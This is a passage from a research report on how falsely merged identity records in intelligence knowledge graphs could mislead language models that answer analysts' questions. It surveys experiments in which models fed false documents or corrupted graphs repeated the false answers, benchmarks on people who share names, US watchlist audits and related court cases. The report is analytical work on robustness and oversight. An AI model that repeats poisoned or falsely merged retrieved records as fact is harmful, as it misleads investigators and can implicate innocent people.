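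The form of the information also matters. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) gave models documents containing false answers, either as text or after GraphRAG had turned them into a graph. GPT-4o-mini answered 96 percent of the questions correctly with no documents, 71 percent with the false documents as text, and 11 percent with a graph made from those documents and nearly the same instructions as for the text. This may be because extraction removes the surrounding detail that makes a false statement look suspicious, but the study did not test this explanation.

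The results also depended on the model's instructions. When Amamou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to rely on the graph alone, it answered no questions correctly. When they told it to combine the graph with its own knowledge, it flagged errors every time and answered 35 percent correctly. The paper also reports that it corrected 86 percent of the errors it flagged, which is hard to reconcile with the 35 percent. An agency would have good reason to restrict a model to the graph, since it wants answers based on its own records, but doing so gives up whatever protection the model's training could have provided.

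What a language model learned in training can also introduce identity errors. In its cleaning step, DEG-RAG used a language model to score how reasonable each relationship was. One relationship named a Michael Scott as a defendant in a lawsuit by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The model confused him with the fictional Michael Scott from the television series *The Office* and gave the relationship a score of 0.1 out of 1, low enough for deletion.

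### People the model has never heard of

Nearly all of these questions concern public facts, but an intelligence graph consists largely of private individuals, about whom a model has learned little or nothing. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures how well models recognise particular names, and gives credit only for a verified fact that a model could not have guessed. Asking in Chinese instead of English barely changed the scores. Rewording a question is unlikely to help if the model has not learned about the person.

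For such people, a model could not correct the error, as models sometimes did in the Milan experiment, because it would not know the true answer. It is also more likely to accept the false merge because the facts are plausible, they arrive as a graph, and its instructions probably tell it to rely on them. If the merged record could just as well describe one man, no model can detect the error from the text alone.

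The experiments do not show that models follow a graph more readily when they know nothing about the subject, although in principle that lack of knowledge makes private individuals the worst case. Dell'Oro compared questions that GPT-4.1 nano could answer without a graph with questions that it could not. With GCR and slight changes to the graph, the model gave the altered answer to 72 percent of the first group and 67 percent of the second. With significant changes, the figures were 59 and 58 percent.

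The comparison could hide a real difference, because many of the questions classed as ones the model could not answer were ones it could. Dell'Oro checked 100 of the answers marked wrong in the test without a graph, and 44 were acceptable. Failing a question about a celebrity's spouse is also different from never having encountered the person. A direct test would use private or invented people, and none of these studies did.

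The logic supports only the narrower conclusion that a model has one fewer way to answer correctly when the question is about a private person. No one has yet measured whether it then repeats the graph's content, declines to answer or makes something up.

### Documents about people with the same name

Other experiments test whether a model mixes up different people as it reads, before any false merge, when the documents about each person are still separate.

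*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) contains 36,098 questions built from Wikipedia's lists of people, places and things that share a name. One question is which state Judge Day was born in. The model receives documents about three judges of that name, who were born in Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island. A complete answer gives all three states and identifies the judge born in each. A merged answer gives more than one state without identifying the judges, and Lee and colleagues consider this the most problematic because it can mislead the reader. The other three categories are partial answers, answers that give one state without identifying the judge, and answers that give no state.

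With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave complete answers to 58 percent of the questions and Mistral-7B to 43 percent. Without examples, the share was about 20 percentage points lower for GPT-4 and 10 points lower for Mistral-7B. A model could fail by leaving somebody out as well as by giving a merged answer, so not all of the remaining answers were merged. Half of the questions have three or more correct answers.

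These models often failed to keep the entities apart, even though each document concerned one entity and contained its full name, such as Charles Bernard Day. A model reading a fused graph would have a harder task. After a false merge, the graph may hold only one name and one combined description, in which case even a model that would have kept the documents apart cannot separate the entities.

Real collections of records also contain errors, which makes the task harder. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) extended AmbigDocs with false and irrelevant documents to create RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 questions. Each question has, on average, about two correct answers and between five and six documents. In one example, a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth comes with documents that give 1963, 1956 and 1998. A good answer includes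 1963, which is right for the basketball player, and 1956, which is right for a professor of the same name, but leaves out 1998, which is false.

The best standard method, using Llama 3.3 70B, reached an exact match score of only 32.6. Wang and colleagues explain that the two problems call for opposite responses. A system that picks one true fact will discard the professor, while one that reports every version will repeat the false date. An analyst who finds two birth years under the name Melnik also has to decide whether to keep one or both, as does software that resolves contradictions on a merged node.

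All the standard methods also did worse as the number of documents per answer became more uneven. If nine documents describe the basketball player and one describes the professor, a model can easily overlook the professor. In a graph, the person with more records would have the same advantage, and copies of a single watchlist entry would increase it.

Wang and colleagues got better results by having a separate copy of the model answer from each document. Another step summarised the answers, and the copies could then revise their own. This beat the other methods by up to 11.4 points on AmbigDocs. It also helped on RAMDocs, but a large gap remained. The method works only while the documents are still separate.

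Two benchmarks from 2026 use more carefully chosen namesakes, which are closer than random pairs to the mistakes that matching software makes. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) covers 84 historical figures from the Mongol world and includes different people with identical names. Gopal and colleagues selected the false pairs in their alias test partly by occupation and country, and in 99.8 percent of those pairs the two people shared an occupation. But both benchmarks test only whether two names belong to the same person, without putting wrong decisions into a graph or measuring their effect on answers.

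### Where the results agree and where they conflict

In these experiments, where errors occurred mattered more than how many there were. Zhou and colleagues did more damage by deleting one fact than by deleting thousands at random across the graph. Wu and colleagues deleted 40 percent of the facts in a graph, starting with the rarest types, and accuracy changed only from 64.9 to 65.3 percent. Most of the deleted facts were irrelevant to the questions. An agency should be cautious about copying this method, because its analysts may be looking for a rare type of relationship, such as a weapons delivery.

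Sui and Zhou each found that a partly wrong graph can still be better than none, but they tested questions about well-known subjects, with damage that was mostly unrelated to the question. Neither result covers a question about a person whose own node is wrong.

Studies conflict on whether graphs are safer than ordinary text. In Sui's tests, GPT-4o made fewer unsupported claims with a graph than with Wikipedia passages, but Amamou and colleagues found that a graph made a model far more likely to repeat false information. On medical questions, Wu and colleagues found that one graph system retrieved more of the necessary evidence than ordinary retrieval (84 percent against 72), but much less of what it retrieved was relevant (39 percent against 63). In *LinearRAG*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a similar loss of relevance, which they attribute to errors in building the graph.

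Much of the conflict probably comes from differences between the graphs. Sui used DBpedia, where people have already told the entities apart, while language models extracted the other graphs from text. A fused police graph falls somewhere between the two, because its records are structured but software has decided which of them belong together.

DEG-RAG and AmbigDocs also appear to conflict over merging, because they measured different things. DEG-RAG improved answers by merging on a large scale, while AmbigDocs treats merging as the worst kind of error. Merging two names for one concept removes a duplicate, but merging two different judges gives one of them the other's birthplace. DEG-RAG did both kinds of merging, and its evaluation could not penalise the second.

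None of these studies merged the records of two similar people, questioned a model about them and scored the answers against the truth, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. DEG-RAG made false merges, but of concepts, and did not check the answers for accuracy. Sui and colleagues checked accuracy, but moved facts at random. AmbigDocs has real people with the same name, but keeps their documents separate. The models tested were also more than a year old by late 2026, and newer ones may be better at noticing contradictions where the graph has kept them. Any estimate of how often a false merge of two people changes a model's answer therefore still rests on inference.

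## Government audits of watchlists and their false matches

US government auditors have examined a real intelligence database, the terrorist watchlist, and records of what happened when officers got a match. Experiments on damaged graphs, by contrast, use public facts and artificial errors. The auditors did not test language models, but the errors they describe would carry over into a fused graph if an agency built one from these records.

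These errors include both misidentifications and mistaken listings, and it's easy to take a figure about one for a figure about the other.

### How the list is fed and copied

The FBI manages the list through the Terrorist Screening Center, which opened in December 2003 and became the Threat Screening Center in March 2025. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), entries generally come from two sources: the FBI's case database and a classified database of terrorist identities at the National Counterterrorism Center. An entry goes through four steps:

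1. An agency nominates a person, giving identifying details and the grounds for suspicion.
2. Analysts review the nomination, at the National Counterterrorism Center for international terrorism or at the FBI for domestic terrorism.
3. The screening center reviews it again and accepts or rejects it.
4. The screening center sends the identifying details to the systems that officers use at borders, airports, consulates and traffic stops, and to some foreign governments.

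The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also keeps a synchronized copy of the watchlist and shares entries with fusion centers, the state-run offices where police and federal agencies pool intelligence. According to DHS's privacy assessment *Automated Targeting System*, the border agency's targeting system takes in the watchlist along with other data. A graph that combined police, border and airline data could therefore receive the same entry by three routes, and the copies would not corroborate one another.

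The exported copies contain less than the original. In a 2007 audit, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reported that screening systems received only five identifying fields for matching. An entry needed just a partial name and one other detail, such as a date of birth. The police report in the Melnik example gave a surname, an initial and a birth year, which would probably have been enough. GAO describes a stricter rule today that requires a nomination to include enough detail for analysts to tell whether someone matches it. But the grounds for suspicion stay mainly in the classified database, so an exported entry doesn't give a language model enough information to assess how strong the case is.

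### Calls to confirm a match

When software finds a possible match, the officer can call the screening center. Staff there search the watchlist and other databases to decide whether the traveller is the listed person. The 2007 audit covers more than 99,000 such calls between December 2003 and May 2007. Staff confirmed the match in about 53,000 calls (53.4 percent) and ruled it out in about 43,000 (43.4 percent). They could not settle the remaining 3.2 percent and passed them to the FBI.

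Other counts give similar results. GAO found in 2006 that about half of the possible matches sent to the center through January of that year were misidentifications. In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that oversees counterterrorism programmes, reported that 40 percent of people initially flagged were not the listed person. Just Security's critical commentary *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* gives this figure.

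The call figures probably make the matching software look better than it is, because officers dismiss some false hits without calling. In the earlier screening example, the software produced 99 true hits and about 1,000 false ones, so 9 percent of its hits were correct. Suppose officers ruled out nine in ten of the false hits by checking other details, then called the center about the rest. The center would record 99 true hits and about 100 false ones, so about half of the hits in its records would be correct, even though the software's own rate was still 9 percent. It is not known how many false hits officers actually dismiss. GAO noted in 2006 that agencies and airlines generally had no statistics on the possible matches they resolved themselves.

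The number of calls also measures encounters rather than people, so a traveler who shares a listed person's name and flies every month can account for a dozen calls in a year.

A confirmed match means only that the center believes the traveller is the person described in the entry. If the entry should never have existed, the call still counts as a match. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*, a report from August 2025, describes another error that can lead to a confirmed match, a false merge within the watchlist that puts an innocent traveller's identifying details in a terrorist's record. If the broker's entry contained the engineer's passport number, the software would match the engineer on a supposedly unique number, and the center could easily confirm it. The audit would then count a linkage error among the 53.4 percent of correct matches.

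Calls from police are incomplete in a different way. For its 2026 report, GAO held 26 interviews with officials representing 55 police departments, sheriffs' offices, fusion centers and similar bodies. Five interviews produced no answer on whether officers consistently called when they should. In 12 of the other 21, officials said that their officers did not, and in nine they said that officers did. These figures are not a national estimate, because GAO chose four states partly for their high numbers of reported encounters.

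Officials said some officers don't call the center because they don't know what the list is for, are too busy, or miss the instruction to call among the other search results on the screen. Others don't call because they have decided that the person in front of them is not the one on the list. The center accepts this last reason, since calls about every possible match would overload its staff. A missing call can therefore mean either an obvious non-match or a true match that nobody reported.

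A small unit at the center used to sample alerts from the national police database and check for a corresponding call, but the unit closed about five years before GAO's report. Police made only about 5 percent of the confirmed matches between 2019 and 2024, so these gaps may have little effect on the national percentages, though they would matter much more in a graph built from police data.

### Records that had already passed a quality check

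The 2007 auditors also tested the entries themselves. They took 105 records that had been through the center's routine quality checks and found that 38 percent, or about 40 records, still had problems. In 35 records, identifying details differed between the watchlist and the databases that supplied or used it. Seven records had not reached all the screening systems they should have, and five had incorrect instructions for officers. (Some records had more than one problem.)

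These are mostly disagreements between copies. At least one copy may be wrong, but that does not show that the center listed the wrong person. The test could also miss serious errors. If the engineer's passport number had been in the broker's record from the start, every copy would agree and the record would pass. The sample was small, and the auditors had picked at least part of it by judgment, so the 38 percent cannot be applied to the whole list.

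Records differed between systems partly because the FBI entered its own international cases directly into a police database before sending them through the normal process. Its analysts often added details from case files to the police copy, and those details never reached the other systems. The auditors found inconsistencies in 16 of 25 international FBI records. The domestic records, which followed a simpler route, were generally accurate. Two systems with different versions of the same entry could therefore compute different match scores for the same traveller.

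More thorough checks worked better. Between July 2006 and January 2007, the center had reviewed every record on its No Fly list, which bars people from boarding aircraft, and cut the list from 71,872 records to 34,230. It moved most of the people it removed to a list for extra screening, while 5,086 records belonged on neither list. The auditors tested 15 of the reviewed records and found no inaccuracies. But the review corrected decisions about how to treat people, and the shorter list does not show that the removed records had been attached to the wrong travellers.

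The audit's best evidence of false splits is its count of duplicates. The auditors searched for records that agreed on all five core identifying fields and found 2,533 repeated combinations, covering 6,262 records. One combination appeared 19 times. At least a fifth of the duplicate records disagreed on something else, such as handling instructions. In one case, a record described a man as "armed and dangerous with violent tendencies" and noted an arrest warrant, but the other record for him included neither warning. A language model that retrieved only the second record would omit both warnings even if it reported that record accurately.

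These duplicates made up less than 1 percent of a list that then had more than 700,000 records. An exact search like this misses duplicates that spell a person's name differently, such as Yuriy Melnyk and Jurij Melnyk. It can also count two people as one if their records agree on all five fields. The figure is therefore a count of possible duplicates rather than an estimate of how many people had more than one record.

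It is also normal for one person to have several records, because the list stores aliases as separate identities. At the end of 2008 it held more than 1.1 million identities. The center had estimated in September that they belonged to about 400,000 people. An agency that treated every identity as a person would create many false splits.

In September 2006 the center found 2,682 records in its database that it was not exporting to any screening system. It determined that 2,118 of them should not have been on the watchlist. Staff checked the other 564 by hand and found that eight described people who did need to be listed, so agencies had to nominate them again. The 2,118 unwanted records could not have caused anyone to be stopped at an airport through the normal exports. But a graph built directly from the central database would have included them, and the center did not set up a way to delete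 them until April 2007.

### What the 35 percent refers to

The best-known figure from these audits, 35 percent, comes from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009). The American Civil Liberties Union's *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist* presented it as an error rate for the list, but the audit supports a narrower claim.

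In February 2008 the auditors received a list of 68,669 watchlist identities that came from the FBI. They found that 35 percent, or about 24,000, belonged to FBI cases without a current terrorism designation. Many of these cases had classifications that were outdated or unrelated to terrorism. The FBI's identities made up only about 6 percent of the full watchlist, so the finding does not cover most entries.

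A missing designation also suggested that an entry might be wrong but did not prove it. In a sample, the auditors found many people whom the FBI had listed properly but should have removed after closing the case. One man stayed on the list for nearly five years after his case closed. These listings were mistaken, but all of them could still identify the right person. An ACLU lawyer said that the audit explained why Senator Edward Kennedy and Congressman John Lewis had trouble flying. Outdated entries can contribute to such trouble when a traveller resembles someone who should no longer be listed, but removing them all would not help travellers who share a name with someone who belongs on the list.

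The auditors also examined 216 terrorism investigations at three FBI field offices, and these give a better picture of how the list went wrong:

| What the auditors checked | What they found | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| 216 investigations | In 32, the FBI had failed to list one or more subjects | Missing entry |
| 95 new cases with a nomination | 74 nominations were late, and took 42 days on average | Missing entry for a time |
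| 12 open cases with a newly found official identifier | In 8, the agent had not added it to the list | Weak evidence for matching |
| 85 closed cases | 7 subjects were still listed against policy, and the FBI had removed 61 late | Mistaken listing |

The third row is the most relevant to record linkage, because a new passport number helps officers recognise a listed man under another name and clear other people who share his name. Twelve cases are too few to give a reliable rate. Many of the agents said they did not know that the watchlist fed other databases, so they did not see how a passport number in a case file could help an officer at the border.

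Nine former subjects whose cases had been closed came up in 13 encounters while they were waiting to be removed from the watchlist. The auditors confirmed that at least one other person had been mistaken for one of them because of an entry that should already have been removed.

Some nominations came with little or no explanation. Another part of the FBI had sent names directly to the National Counterterrorism Center without the required review and had no working process for updating or removing them. Without a record of where a nomination came from and why it was made, a later reviewer or a language model would have little basis for deciding whether the person belongs on the list.

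FBI watchlisting has since improved in at least one respect. Courthouse News reported that a later inspector general's audit found no cases in which the FBI had failed to nominate the subject of an investigation.

### Complaints and what they reveal

Travellers who think the watchlist has caused them trouble can complain to the Department of Homeland Security through a process called redress. GAO's August 2025 report analysed about 20,000 complaints that US citizens, nationals and permanent residents made between December 2021 and September 2023. Most had nothing to do with the watchlist; some people, for example, had been picked at random for extra screening. Only 289 complaints came from people who were on the list or whom screeners had mistaken for someone on it.

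| Outcome | Complaints | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the person's status | 171 | Reviewers found that the listing was justified |
| Removed from the list | 88 | The entry was wrong or no longer justified |
| Mistaken for a listed person | 21 | Linkage error |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the list | 9 | The person's treatment was too strict |

The oversight board reported that roughly a third of the 268 listed Americans who complained in 2022 and 2023 had come off the list. The board almost certainly used the same data as GAO, so its figure is unlikely to be independent support for GAO's result. Without the 21 misidentified people, GAO's total is also 268, and the 88 removals are 33 percent of it.

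Removal from a watchlist does not prove that the original decision was wrong. GAO points out that a person may have been properly listed and later cut ties with a suspect, or that new evidence may have emerged. Just Security's commentary also allows for this, although it suggests that inaccuracy is widespread.

Misidentifications made up 43 percent of the calls in the 2007 audit but only 7 percent of these watchlist complaints. The difference does not show that matching improved, because a traveller who misses several flights has more reason to complain than one whom an officer clears in ten minutes. The government generally refuses to confirm or deny that someone is listed, so people also have to guess why an officer stopped them. The complaints come only from US persons, and the board counted about 6,000 Americans among more than a million people on the list.

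Older figures have similar limits. In 2005 the screening center completed 112 complaint reviews and removed 31 people, but GAO noted that other agencies had already handled thousands of complaints, most of them from misidentified people. The 2007 audit reported that 45 percent of records linked to complaints needed changing or deleting. This does not mean that 45 percent of the people were wrongly listed, because some changes added new information and some may have coincided with routine updates.

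Auditors would have to check a random sample of entries against the original evidence to estimate the list's error rate. To estimate the error rate of the matching step, they would also need a random sample of screened travellers, including those who produced no alert, because calls and complaints don't reveal listed people whom the software missed. No public audit has done this. The oversight board is now less likely to do so, because the president dismissed most of its members within days of its report and it has one member left, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

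### What remains after a clearance

The record of a stop can last long after an officer clears the traveller. According to a privacy notice that the FBI published in the Federal Register (2007), the screening center has a separate system for encounters. Its logs of who used the database can also include the names of people whom an agency searched for and did not find. When the center removes someone from the watchlist, it moves the entry to a restricted archive. Staff may open the archive for purposes such as complaints, lawsuits and audits, but not to decide whom to list.

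The encounter system also covers people travelling with a confirmed match. If the center wrongly confirmed the engineer as the arms broker, it could record Anna Brandt as the companion of a suspected terrorist. Clearing the engineer later would not help her unless somebody also corrected her record.

Retention rules for records upstream of the watchlist can be open-ended. Under a notice from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the National Counterterrorism Center cannot dispose of its terrorist identity records until the National Archives approves a schedule.

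Agencies have several ways to stop the same false match from happening again, and they keep them in different places:

| Situation | Where the hit may remain | Where the correction goes |
|---|---|---|
| The center tells the border agency that it stopped the wrong person | Encounter records | An override record in the border agency's system |
| A traveller complains, and reviewers find a misidentification | Encounter and complaint records | The airport security agency's Cleared List |
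| A police officer gets an alert and does not call | The police database's record of the alert | Nowhere, unless the officer writes it down |
| The center removes someone from the list | The archive and earlier encounter records | The current list, and then its copies |

A successful complaint can also give the traveller a redress control number, a seven-digit number to enter when buying airline tickets. If he enters it, the number helps the airline's screening system tell the engineer from the broker on his next flight. It does not change the record of the previous flight.

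In 2005 the screening center planned a more general remedy, a list of misidentified people that would help clear those whom screeners repeatedly confused with someone on the watchlist. A notice reproduced in vLex's *Privacy Act* describes the list. Later reports describe two separate measures for the same purpose, the border agency's overrides and the airport agency's Cleared List.

It is harder to establish whether a clearance is passed on with the hit. The screening center evidently stores the outcome of each call, because the 2007 auditors could count the outcomes. The FBI's notice allows the center to tell other organisations about negative and inconclusive matches as well as positive ones, but this permission does not ensure that everyone who received the hit will also receive the outcome.

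For the 2007 audit, auditors reviewed complaint files and found that the State Department and the border agency had been slow to revise encounter records after the center changed or removed an entry. In March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations on preventing and correcting watchlist problems, but the detailed version is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether this delay persists.

### What a model would see

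Suppose the engineer lands, the software matches him to the broker's entry, and the officer calls the center. The center rules out a match, and the border agency creates an override. Another agency then copies the encounter records into its fused graph but leaves out the overrides because it treats them as settings for the border software rather than as facts about people.

An analyst asks a language model whether Yuri Melnik has previously come to the authorities' attention. The model finds the stop and answers that border officers flagged him as a possible match to a suspected arms broker. The answer is true and consistent with the graph. An analyst who knew only the 2007 figures might put the chance that Melnik is the listed man at about 53 percent, the share of calls that ended in a match. With the outcome of the stop in the graph, the analyst should put the chance close to zero.

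A blank outcome is also ambiguous. It could mean that the center confirmed the match, that staff could not decide, that the officer never called, or that someone lost the result when copying the data. A careful model could report that the graph contains no outcome, but only if the software retrieves the outcome field even when it is empty. A summary such as "previous watchlist match" does not show whether an outcome was recorded.

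Copying the clearance solves the problem only if it goes to the right person, and identifying that person is itself a record linkage task. In the falsely merged Melnik node, the engineer's clearance would appear beside the broker's watchlist entry. A model could then tell an analyst investigating the broker that officers had already checked him and found he was not the man on the list.

None of the audits tested a language model, so this account of the model's answer is inferred from how the records work. The audits do document the practices it relies on: agencies record false hits and store at least some corrections separately, and at least two agencies have updated records of old encounters late.

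## Court cases and public documents on systems in use

Audits count errors across thousands of records but rarely trace one from the person who made it to the person it harmed. Lawsuits sometimes do, because a judge can order an agency to hand over its forms and emails and its staff to testify under oath. But lawsuits are a poor guide to how common an error is, since they come only from people who found out that something was wrong and got a lawyer.

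### A form filled in backwards

The fullest public account of a single watchlist error is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014). It concerns Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect who was studying for a doctorate at Stanford University. She sued the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies in 2006, and Judge William Alsup heard the case without a jury in December 2013.

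In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, filled in a form to put Ibrahim on several watchlists. Ticking a list's box on the form meant recommending that the subject *not* be added to that list. Kelley ticked the lists he wanted her on, which were the State Department's lookout database for visa officers, the "selectee" list of air passengers who get extra screening, and the lists that go to Canada and Australia. He left the No Fly list blank because he didn't want her on it. As a result, Ibrahim was added to the No Fly list and a border inspection database, but to none of the four lists he had chosen.

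This was a mistaken listing, not a record linkage error. The entry described the right woman, and the airline that later found her on the No Fly list had identified her correctly, so better matching software would only have made her more likely to be stopped.

The trial raised a possible confusion between the names of two organisations. Kelley interviewed Ibrahim in December 2004 and asked about Jemaah Islamiyah, which the United States designates as a terrorist organisation. Jemaah Islah Malaysia, which sounds similar, is a professional association, most of whose members studied in the United States or Europe. A system that matched organisations by name could easily link the two. But Alsup expressly declined to find that Kelley had mixed them up, so the case is not evidence of that kind of error.

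### Nine years on and off the lists

On 2 January 2005, Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport to fly to a conference in Hawaii. The airline found her on the No Fly list and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. At about the same time, the Terrorist Screening Center decided that she should not have been on the list and removed her, and she flew the next day.

That quick correction covered only one list. The government kept adding her to other lists and removing her from them for years, often for reasons the trial never revealed.

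| Date | What the government did | Reason, according to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | Took her off the No Fly list, but kept her in the central watchlist, the selectee list and the visa database | She should not have been on the No Fly list |
| January 2005 | Revoked her student visa | Law enforcement interest in her |
| December 2005 | Took her off the selectee list and, at around the same time, added her to the lists for Canada and Australia | None given for the additions |
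| September 2006 | Removed her from the central watchlist | She did not meet the "reasonable suspicion" standard for listing |
| March 2007 | Put her back | None given |
| May 2007 | Removed her again | None given |
| October 2009 | Put her back, and sent the entry only to the visa database and a border database called TECS | A secret exception to the standard |
| December 2009 and late 2013 | Refused her a visa | Classified information, different from the 2004 nomination |

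Kelley's form had kept Ibrahim off the selectee list and out of the visa database, but according to the findings she was in both after the arrest (first row). The findings do not show how she was added.

The visa revocation is the best-documented step, and the officials who handled it were in much the same position as a language model reading an exported watchlist entry. On 3 January 2005 a State Department official described a stack of pending revocations, which included Ibrahim's, that were based on FBI entries and contained "virtually no derogatory information". The office didn't have time to call the agent on every case to learn why the FBI was interested in the person, so it decided to treat the opening of an investigation as a sign that the person might be ineligible for a visa.

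In February another email described the idea as "to revoke first and resolve the issues later". Its writer guessed that Ibrahim would probably qualify for a visa if she applied again. But the State Department had by then added a record to its own database warning future visa officers that she might be inadmissible on terrorism grounds. The emails suggest that this warning was based on the FBI's interest in her, so it did not corroborate the FBI's entry.

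Alsup did not find that the mistake on the form caused everything that followed. He wrote that Ibrahim reasonably suspected a connection between her later troubles and the original mistake, "whether true or not". The emails about the 2005 revocation point to the FBI's investigation of her, which existed regardless of which boxes Kelley ticked. The later visa refusals were based on separate, classified information. Alsup read it and concluded that, if accurate, it justified refusing her.

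The government conceded at trial that Ibrahim was not a threat to national security and never had been. This is compatible with refusing her a visa, because some of the legal grounds for refusal do not require the applicant herself to be a threat. A consular officer wrote "Terrorist" on her 2009 visa refusal, and a language model that found that word would need both facts to describe her fairly.

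### The order to find every copy

Alsup ordered the government to search all of its terrorist watchlists and records, ten of which he named, for the 2004 mistake. He explained that correcting the central watchlist was not enough because that would not automatically change data already sent to other agencies.

The government could either delete the mistaken designation from each copy or add a correction "in the same paragraph" telling readers not to rely on the designation for any purpose. It could not substitute the lists that Kelley had meant to choose. Officials had until 15 April 2014 to swear that they had complied and to describe the steps they had taken for each watchlist.

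The requirement about paragraphs would matter when a language model uses the records, because software often cuts documents into short passages before feeding them to the model. A correction in the same paragraph as the error would probably reach the model with it. A correction in a separate file, such as the border agency's records of cleared travellers, might not. Keeping both in one paragraph offers less protection once software has turned the text into a graph. "Placed on the No Fly list in 2004" and "designation was erroneous" could become separate facts, and a search could return only the first. An agency could prevent this by deleting the first fact or attaching the correction to it.

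The ordinary complaints process had produced much less. Ibrahim filed a complaint in March 2005. The reply came a year later and said that officials had changed her records "where it has been determined" that a correction was warranted, but not whether they had found any errors. The unit that reviewed such complaints worked mainly from existing records and did no new fieldwork, although it could contact the agency that had nominated the person. Kelley learned of his mistake only when lawyers questioned him in September 2013, almost nine years after he made it.

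A different data problem disrupted the trial. Ibrahim's daughter, Raihan Mustafa Kamal, was born in Seattle and was due to testify. Border officials checking passengers for her flight from Manila matched her to a watchlist record meant for deciding whether foreigners could enter the country. As a US citizen, she was not subject to those rules. Officials saw within six minutes that she appeared to be a citizen, but the airline's data did not include citizenship, so they asked for extra checks. The email to the airline had the subject line "POSSIBLE NO BOARD REQUEST". She did not travel, and the next day the government added her citizenship to the watchlist record and withdrew the request.

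A missing field caused the harm in this case. A language model with only that watchlist record could not have determined her citizenship, but one that could also search passport records might have found it as quickly as the officials did.

### A match on first and last name

Alsup compared the spread of watchlist information to "a bad credit report that will never go away". *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021, concerned actual credit reports and did involve record linkage, through a very simple matching rule.

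TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold lenders an alert that flagged customers who might be on a Treasury Department sanctions list. The list includes terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom US businesses generally may not deal. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, software compared only the customer's first and last names with the names on the list. If both names matched, TransUnion marked the customer as a potential match.

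Sergio Ramirez found out about his alert when he tried to buy a car in 2011. The salesman refused to sell to him because his name was on a "terrorist list", and his wife bought the car instead.

TransUnion misidentified Ramirez as another man, who was correctly named on the sanctions list. In Ibrahim's case, by contrast, the listing itself was a mistake. The remedy for Ramirez's misidentification was for TransUnion to compare more information.

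An earlier lawsuit had given TransUnion good reason to know this. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in a dissent that Sandra Cortez had sued the company after it confused her with a woman born 27 years after her. TransUnion then stopped accepting merely similar names and began describing people as potential matches, but it still did not compare birth dates or middle initials. In the earlier illustration of match weights, a conflicting birth year alone cut the odds of a match about twentyfold. Thomas also noted that TransUnion could not confirm that any alert it had sold was accurate.

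The lawsuit covered 8,185 people who had alerts in their files. During the seven months at issue, TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses and none on the other 6,332. These figures don't give an error rate, because the class included only people who had asked for their files and been sent a particular mailing, and because the figures don't include how many customers the software checked.

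The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm from TransUnion's careless matching. It compared the other files to an insulting letter written and left in a desk drawer. The majority also doubted that letting the company's own staff see the alerts would count as publication.

Alsup had taken a similar view of the watchlist. He held that, apart from the mistake the government had already admitted, courts have no occasion to review what it stores about Ibrahim until it takes some concrete action against her. A person whose record has been falsely merged with someone else's may therefore have no case while the merged record stays inside a database. *Ramirez* concerned a private company and a law on credit reports, so it does not settle what would happen if an agency's language model repeated a false merge to one of its analysts. But both rulings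 make it more likely that courts will see such an error only after it has harmed someone.

### From a parked car to a border crossing

A federal lawsuit in Maine concerns systems that agencies use today. The four plaintiffs are residents who watched or filmed immigration agents at work, or whose spouse did. They are suing DHS and several of its parts, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection. Their lawyers include Protect Democracy, an advocacy group. Much of what follows is the plaintiffs' account, which the court has not yet tested at trial.

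According to Protect Democracy's *First Amended Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Polyxenia Pantos was driving to work on 20 January 2026 in a Chevrolet that belonged to Pantos's spouse, Carlyn Williams. Pantos saw a group of unmarked vehicles, pulled over, and photographed the agents for about five minutes without speaking to them. That afternoon, a caller from DHS asked Williams whether anyone else drove her car and warned that people who did "things like that" might end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist.

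In March the couple drove home from Quebec in Pantos's car, a Hyundai. Border officers took their phones and held them for about an hour. One officer asked Williams for the registration of her car. Pantos explained that they had come in the Hyundai, but the officer repeated the question and asked about the Chevrolet's license plate. According to the complaint, neither had mentioned owning a second car.

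The officer's questions suggest that a record about the Chevrolet had reached the border. In April the plaintiffs could only infer this, but the government then had to hand over documents and let lawyers question some of its agents. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed in October, alleges that an agent identified as J.C. created a record on Williams in an investigative database and that this record led to the stop. The public version blacks out how J.C. classified her.

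The motion asks the judge to have Williams's records archived in ICM, the case management system that ICE's investigators use, and in TECS, the border database that received Ibrahim's entry in 2009. The plaintiffs also want to stop the government from restoring the classification without an independent, lawful reason. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, likewise reads the court records as showing that ICE's data on a person can feed border screening.

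This would be a short path from a parked car to a border post:

1. An agent notes a license plate.
2. A database gives the registered owner's name and telephone number.
3. The agent creates a record about the owner in the case system.
4. Border officers see a flag when the owner shows her passport.

This chain could mislead even if every link were accurate. A license plate identifies a car and the registration identifies its owner, but neither identifies the driver. J.C. evidently considered this, since the caller asked Williams who had been driving. A graph that stored only "Williams, seen at immigration operation" would have omitted the uncertainty about who was driving.

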